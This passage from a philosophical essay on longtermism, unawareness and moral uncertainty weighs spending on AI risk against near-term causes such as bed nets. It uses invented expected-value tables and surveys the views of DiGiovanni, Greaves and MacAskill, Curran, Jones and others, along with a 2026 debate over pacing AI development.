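A range like the one in the table assumes that we at least know what could happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we don't. There are possible outcomes that no one has thought of, and those we can name are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of space.

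Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds and then realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help a hostile one take over. You now have to guess how many other drawbacks you have missed. People may mainly notice considerations that support their existing inclination to act or to be cautious, so the considerations we have found may not be typical of the ones we have missed.

DiGiovanni illustrates the result with AI control, which means methods for using AI systems safely even if they have bad goals. In one of his cases, control work makes a future ruled by rogue AI two percentage points less likely. The chance of one shaped by benevolent humans rises by one point, that of a malevolent human future by 0.1, and that of everything else by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the work is worth

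−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. The table gives this pair of estimates and two others.

| What differs between the two estimates | Net value on the first | Net value on the second |
|---|---|---|
| The benevolent future is worth 2, or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The chance of rogue AI rule falls by 0.5 points, or rises by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
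| When the chance of rogue AI rule falls, benevolent humans gain all of it, or only a fifth | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni admits that he made the numbers up, but his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. Greaves and MacAskill disagree. In a passage he quotes, they accept imprecise probabilities but deny that any reasonable set of them includes one on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

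In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) turns this into an argument with three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who added up all the consequences would find it better. Second, we have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is vague enough. Third, our picture is that vague for any two acts now open to us. DiGiovanni concludes that an impartial concern for consequences gives us no grounds for preferring any act to any other.

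The conclusion is startling because it applies to saving a million people as well as to working on AI. Some philosophers take it as proof that a premise must be false. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see which act has better total consequences, and that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still give us reasons to act. Those values explain why his view doesn't permit murder. But the third premise is still ambitious, since a few plausible examples about AI can't show that every comparison is hopeless.

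### Ways of deciding anyway

The most common answer is that we have to choose something, so we should use a best guess. In the stipulated example, if the best guess for s-risk is the middle of its range, +0.05 points, the act has a net value of +0.005. But the middle depends on where the range ends. If the upper limit were +0.35 points instead of +0.2, the middle would be +0.125 and the net value would be −0.0025. DiGiovanni adds that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose one act over the other.

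Gregory Lewis, who defends using best guesses, argues that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so our guesses about which acts are best should also be better than nothing. DiGiovanni counts this as weak evidence, because earlier attempts to work out how to help the whole world have so often turned up considerations that reversed the conclusion. MacAskill suggests that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out. DiGiovanni objects that each new discovery should change our view of what else we have missed, so the harms and benefits are unlikely to cancel exactly. When a commenter said we should then correct our estimates for the known bias, DiGiovanni answered that the evidence of bias points in several directions.

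DiGiovanni is right that ignorance doesn't make harms and benefits exactly equal. But people who use imprecise probabilities must decide where their range begins and ends, and those limits can be as arbitrary as a single best guess. Richard Ngo points out that we manage to make ordinary decisions even though they also involve vague models and things we haven't thought of. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday decisions differ only in degree, but he thinks we understand them well enough that small changes in our assumptions don't reverse the answer.

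Another answer is to prefer acts that look good on every reasonable estimate, or that we can reverse. Saving money until we know more has option value, as any delay does. An act is robust only if its aim is good and it achieves that aim without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Work to reduce the chance of AI takeover may fail the first condition if the humans who stay in charge are worse than the AI, and the second if it makes companies complacent.

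Finding a robust act still leaves some choices unsettled. Suppose a project is certain to add 0.001. It beats doing nothing, so the maximality rule forbids doing nothing. But the risky act in the stipulated example may be worth 0.019 more than the project or 0.011 less, so the rule still permits it. If the money for the project would otherwise have paid for the risky act, we can't say that funding the project does good.

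People can also set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the rest. In practice this usually favours near-term causes such as bed nets, whose benefits we can measure. But leaving consequences out is hard to justify. Bed nets affect who lives in the far future just as AI policy does, and DiGiovanni finds it arbitrary how we group effects into those we can weigh and those we can't. Someone who cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, can set aside the distant effects only because they give no guidance, not because they don't matter. That seems a reasonable basis for a decision if nothing better is available.

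### Ignoring the stakes or playing safe

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments took even a 1% risk of billions of deaths at face value, cost-benefit analysis could lead them to consider stopping AI development, on hardly any evidence. This is a good reason not to treat 1% as established, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk out of the calculations. Doing so in effect assigns it a probability of zero, which has no better support than 1%.

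Precaution does not give a clear answer when there is more than one danger, because two cautious people can reach opposite decisions. In the stipulated example, someone who judges each option by its worst possible expected value will do nothing, because acting could be worth −0.01 and doing nothing is worth 0. Someone who wants to keep the largest possible mistake small will act, because acting loses at most 0.01 compared with doing nothing, while doing nothing could forgo 0.02.

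Even a wide range of probabilities can sometimes settle a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs 0.05 units, it is worth having whenever the risk is above 0.005%. If it costs one unit, the risk has to be above 0.1%. If a government can only place the risk between 0.01% and 10%, the policy is worth having throughout that range at the lower cost, but only in part of it at the higher cost. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that suit many estimates, but an expensive restriction could also be right if better evidence raised the lower limit.

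The comparison between extinction and extreme suffering is harder to settle in this way. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and has a probability between 1% and 10%, its expected loss is between 0.01 and 0.1. If astronomical suffering counts as a loss of 10 and has a probability between 0.001% and 1%, its expected loss is between 0.0001 and 0.1. Depending on which estimates are used, the expected loss from extinction could be up to 1,000 times larger than that from astronomical suffering, or up to 10 times smaller.

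## How the stakes are weighed against other moral claims

Even if the expected value of a good future is astronomical, it might still be wrong to let a patient die for the sake of it. Many philosophers accept that one outcome can be far better than another but deny that we must always bring about the better one. They think that people have rights, that we owe more to some people than to others, and that there are limits to what anyone is morally required to do.

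### From the best outcome to a duty

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend one claim about value and another about duty. The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions we face today, an option has to be close to the best for the far future in order to be close to the best overall. The claim about duty is that we ought to choose such an option. To get from value to duty, they use an argument with two premises:

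- We ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious rights stand in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor.
- The most important decisions we face today meet these conditions.

The first premise allows that torture could always be wrong and that a parent could always be permitted to save her own child. It requires only that people should make minor sacrifices when the stakes are very high, as many think citizens should in wartime by giving up luxuries, living apart from their families and even risking their lives.

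The second premise depends on numerical estimates. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars, carefully spent, has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If 10¹⁴ people would live in the future without such a catastrophe, that spending saves an expected billion lives at a dollar each, compared with $5,000 per life saved with bed nets. They reject as unreasonable the estimate of 0.001 lives saved per $100, which assumes that there would be 10¹⁴ future people, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.001%, and that a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk. They admit that the issue is contentious.

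If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the 1 in 100,000 chance saves an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, which is more than it costs to save a life with bed nets. On these figures, the very high stakes come entirely from counting people who do not exist yet.

The other conditions in the second premise are easiest to meet when someone is choosing a career or deciding where to give a fixed charitable budget. Greaves and MacAskill find the argument less clear for decisions about how much to give in total, or how much a society should spend on the far future.

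### Small chances for many people, large ones for a few

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the first premise. He uses a well-known case in which a man trapped under equipment at a television station is receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers there are. Yet if small pleasures add up, a large enough audience would lose more than he suffers. So it seems at least permissible to choose the worse outcome, however much value is at stake.

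Future people may have a lot at stake, but each of them may gain only a tiny chance of a benefit from what we do now. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist who can pay for either a medical treatment or AI research. The treatment would almost certainly save ten patients. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. It would save an expected 50 lives, about five times as many as the treatment.

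Curran thinks Arthur must save the ten. Each patient has a complaint against being left to die, and each of the hundred million has a complaint against missing a one-in-two-million improvement in their chance of survival. Some theories let us add up smaller complaints if they are serious enough compared with the larger ones. For Curran, a smaller complaint is serious enough if a person could permissibly refuse to bear that burden to spare somebody else the larger one. A person can't permissibly refuse to cross a road to save a choking child because of a tiny risk of being hit by a car. So, by this test, tiny risks can't outweigh near-certain deaths, however many people face the risks.

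An AI catastrophe would kill all of the hundred million people or none of them, so Arthur will almost certainly save nobody. He therefore can't tell the ten patients that he is letting them die to save fifty others, whoever they turn out to be. He could fairly say this if the hundred million faced separate risks, because the number of deaths would then be close to what he expects.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning rules out too much. A soldier in the Second World War, or a voter in an election, gives any other particular person only a tiny expected benefit. Greaves and MacAskill still think some people in such positions have a duty to act. They concede that none of their examples involves leaving identified people to die.

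Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, discusses a case that is harder for her own view to handle. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either make the city safe or pay to cure one dying man, Donald. Surely it should protect the city, which saves an expected 5,000 lives, but a strict comparison of individual complaints favours Donald.

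Her main answer is that governments run programmes of many projects against disasters. One project has a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving anyone, but 10,000 unrelated projects would have a better than 99% chance of saving at least one city. She doubts that anyone could assemble enough projects to be similarly confident of preventing a distant catastrophe. She admits that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems worthwhile but is hard to justify on the strict view.

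Curran's objection is strong when the change in risk is tiny, as it is for most donors, but much weaker for some government decisions about AI. If a policy lowered the risk that AI kills everyone from 5% to 4%, each person's chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. Few people think anyone must accept a 1 in 100 risk of death to save a stranger, so by Curran's own test the complaints of those denied this protection may count.

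### Duties to people who do not exist yet

Because almost anything we do changes who is born later, making the far future better mostly doesn't make anyone better off than they would otherwise have been. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen objects that we may have no duty to raise well-being in this impersonal way, even if it is the best thing we can do. His example is a woman, Hiroko, who can have a mildly happy child or no child. Few people would say she has to have the child, even if they think the world would be better for it.

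Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to argue that we have a duty to improve future lives even when our choices change who will live them. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any climate policy will change who those people are. Without such a duty, we would have little duty to limit warming. This is a good argument for improving future lives, but a weaker one for preventing extinction. Someone can think we should leave a habitable planet to any people who come after us without thinking we must ensure that there are such people.

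Preventing extreme suffering is easier to fit into ordinary duties, because hardly anyone denies that we have reason not to create miserable people. A forum post, *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, argues that we have the same kind of reason to create happy people, whether or not acting on it is a duty. If we can avoid creating a miserable person for that person's own sake, the argument goes, we can also create a happy person for theirs. People who accept the Asymmetry reject this inference, because they think we have reason not to create miserable people but no corresponding reason to create happy ones.

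We may also owe more to people who are close to us. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, considers whether a generation may favour its nearer descendants as relatives favour one another, which he calls discounting for kinship. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would reduce the weight of future people enough to undermine longtermism. Whether it would depends on whether the weight keeps shrinking with each generation. If every future person counts for a thousandth of a living one, 10¹⁴ future people count for as much as 10¹¹ living people. But if each generation counts for half as much as the one before it, and all are the same size, all future generations together count for as much as the present one, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

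Lloyd argues that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, although he says almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the idea.

Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that people of the distant future already have rights, because they are persons with a sufficient probability of existing. In his view, if we chose trivial comforts over preventing terrible climate damage two thousand years from now, we would already be wronging those future people, even if a later generation repaired the damage. But he thinks their rights are weaker than those of people who already exist. He concludes that this view is incompatible with strong longtermism but compatible with treating the far future as one of our key priorities.

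### Rights, sacrifices and rulers

The argument from high stakes doesn't justify atrocities, because its first premise applies only when an action violates no serious rights. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the French Revolution's possible long-run benefits would justify the guillotine. They answer that the strongest rights are absolute or nearly so, and that a similar benefit can almost always be achieved another way. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

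People who think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake have more trouble with astronomical stakes. Suppose it is wrong to kill an innocent person unless this saves a million others. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ in extinction risk is worth an expected hundred million lives. If expected lives count, it could be permissible to kill someone for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction. We can avoid this by requiring near certainty that the million will be saved, but then we need to explain why such a tiny chance can create a duty to give if it can't justify a killing.

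Rulers could also abuse the argument by claiming that any harm they do is small compared with the future they are protecting, which nobody alive can check. The blog post *against longtermism* raises a milder concern, that people will adjust the numbers until they can argue against funding any charity. Sincere people can go wrong too. Greaves and MacAskill grant that someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of speeding up science. They think a reasonable estimate can allow for what we may be missing, but a ruler who wants emergency powers is unlikely to make a reasonable estimate.

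Longtermists have a good answer of their own, which is to count the harm done by trusting such rulers. Suppose one in a thousand is right and lowers existential risk by one percentage point, while each of the others raises it by a hundredth of a percentage point through war or misrule. On these invented figures, the average ruler raises the risk by about 0.009 percentage points, so even someone who cares only about the far future should want firm limits on all of them.

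Another objection is that acting on vast stakes would require too much of us. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to what we can be morally required to do, society today and most people in rich countries are far below it. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh, quoted in the post on stakes sensitivity, denies that we have a general duty to do the most good. She thinks we should help others often enough and have some freedom to choose how.

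The post's reply is an example in which a person is drowning and you have your finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. Supporting music as your cause wouldn't be a decent reason to refuse to press it. You might instead press a different button that helps the arts, but not if the first would prevent a genocide.

This is persuasive when helping requires no sacrifice. But a donor who buys bed nets instead of funding AI research is still saving lives, so the example doesn't show that she acts wrongly. The post adds that good people want to do more than the minimum duty requires. Even if that is true, it shows only that working for the far future is good, not that it overrides a duty to somebody else.

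Greaves and Tarsney write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true. The difference affects how much to spend. For instance, the first billion dollars spent on AI safety might do far more good than the same amount spent on bed nets, while the hundredth billion might not.

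### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Someone who finds several of these views plausible still has to act. One proposal is to rate each option under each view, average the ratings weighted by the person's confidence in each view, and choose the option with the highest average. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Suppose Arthur is 99% confident in a theory on which saving the patients is better by 1 unit, and 1% confident in the total view, on which funding the AI research is better by 10¹⁰ units. The research then has an expected advantage of 0.01 × 10¹⁰ = 100 million units, against 0.99 for the patients. Even if Arthur found Curran's argument almost completely convincing, the research would still come first unless his confidence in the total view fell below about one in ten billion.

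The calculation assumes that a unit means the same on both theories. It is hard to see what could make that true, since a theory about individual complaints may have no way to convert the wrong of abandoning ten patients into a number of future lives. We can instead rescale the theories so that each has the same total stakes. The simplest method sets the gap between each theory's best and worst options in a decision to 1. The comparison then favors helping the patients by 0.99 to 0.01.

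This prevents the swamping but has a serious drawback. Suppose you are 60% confident in a theory on which you should return a library book today, as you promised, and 40% confident in one on which you should break the promise to prevent a million deaths. If each theory's stakes are set to 1, you return the book.

A better method spreads each theory's total of 1 over many decisions. In the next table, nearly all of the total view's stakes are in Arthur's decision, while the rival theory's are spread evenly.

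| Method | Weight for AI research | Weight for the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness on the original scales | 100,000,000 | 0.99 |
| Rescale within this one decision | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Rescale over 10 decisions | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| Rescale over 1,000 decisions | 0.01 | 0.00099 |

The research wins again once we include enough decisions, and nobody has a good argument for where to stop.

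Bostrom and Ord suggest imagining a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. If we had 1% confidence in the total view, it would have one delegate out of a hundred. She would lose any simple majority vote, but the delegates can bargain. She might support the others on everything else if they agreed to spend a small share of the budget on preventing catastrophes. This seems close to what many thoughtful people already do. But the result depends on the voting rules and on how the delegates bargain, which we can only guess. And if a minority view were right about an enormous wrong, preventing that wrong would still get only a small share of our efforts.

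Lexical views of suffering are harder to weigh against other moral claims than large finite stakes are. If we represent a lexical view by giving extreme suffering infinite weight, then even 0.1% confidence in it determines every choice that affects the expected amount of such suffering. A finite weight, such as MacAskill's 4 to 10, does not have this effect. But other views can also involve infinite weights, such as a religious view on which eternal salvation is at stake, and when two such views conflict, expected choiceworthiness cannot rank the options.

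In a moral parliament, a lexical view that we find 5% likely has five delegates out of a hundred. They would probably trade all their other votes for efforts to prevent extreme suffering. But the other 95 can refuse, so preventing extreme suffering no longer has the absolute priority that the lexical view gives it. Supporters of the view may object, but if we let a theory's claims about its own importance settle the matter, the most extreme theory will always win.

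A more modest argument for preventing extreme suffering is that it looks good on almost every moral theory. The next table uses invented values, with the best project on each view set to 1.

| Moral view | Preventing extinction | Preventing extreme suffering | Bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, equal weights | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only suffering counts | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Person-affecting view with the Asymmetry | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

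Preventing extreme suffering has a positive value under all three views, but whether it ranks above preventing extinction depends on how confident we are in each view. With 50% confidence in the first view, 30% in the second and 20% in the third, preventing extinction scores 0.56 and preventing extreme suffering scores 0.45. With 30% in the first, 50% in the second and 20% in the third, the scores are 0.36 and 0.63.

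The agreement is also incomplete, since some people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. It covers only the aim, so everyone in the parliament could want less extreme suffering and still not know whether a given project would reduce it.

### What governments could justify without longtermism

Governments usually decide whether to pay for a flood barrier by estimating what the added safety is worth to their citizens, without first settling which moral theory is true. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think the longtermist argument is too demanding for a democracy, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis would be easier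 for voters to accept and, they argue, would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one.

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. By that figure, a programme that lowered the risk of death for each of 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 340,000 lives, worth $3.4 trillion, without counting any future generations.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes the same kind of estimate for AI. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the two disasters Jones has in mind. Somebody could use AI to kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered virus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe us out, perhaps without malice.

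At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. Jones calculates that this could justify spending 5% of GDP every year if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how effective the spending is. His full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers, even without placing any value on future generations.

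The 5% is roughly what removing the whole risk would be worth. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would support spending about 0.5% a year. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or less than 0.7% a year over two decades. That is much less than the estimate based on the value of a life, but still around $200 billion a year.

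In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income is as good as the last, people should accept a 33% risk. If income loses its value faster, as many economists assume, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because rich people gain more from living longer than from buying more. But if AI also cut death rates in half, the acceptable risk would be about 25% even under this second assumption, because the people who could die from AI would otherwise die of something else, as in Bostrom's timing model.

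All these estimates need a probability of catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts apply to them too. The estimates are also much better suited to extinction than to the other permanent outcomes. People will pay to avoid their own deaths, but the digital minds who might be most of the victims of astronomical suffering have no money or votes. A mediocre lock-in might not harm anyone alive today. Cost-benefit analysis would count such losses only to the extent that present citizens were willing to pay to prevent them.

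### The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

In September 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, the news agency ANI reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the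 Associated Press reported.

None of these positions requires astronomical stakes. Institutions that react too slowly are a problem whether the danger is a cyberattack or extinction. Zuckerberg's example concerns whether companies can be trusted to delay their own models, and the case against stifling AI depends on what people would lose by waiting. Even the claim that AI could kill everyone concerns eight billion people already alive.

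To see what the future adds, we can work out when a one-year pause would be worthwhile. If AI would halve the world's death rate as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 31 million more deaths at the current rate of 170,000 a day, or 0.4% of everyone alive. If only present people count, the pause saves lives overall when it lowers the risk that AI kills everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points. Losing 2% of a year's income would raise that threshold by less than 0.02 percentage points, using the American value of a life.

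If we also count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, lowering the risk by about three in a billion is enough to justify a pause. So people need to appeal to astronomical stakes only if the pause they want would hardly lower the risk, or would last so long that present people would lose more than they could gain. Counting future lives also magnifies any harm from pausing. If a pause raised the risk by three in a billion, for instance by giving a more reckless developer the lead, we would lose as many expected lives as the reduction would save. Nobody can measure changes that small.
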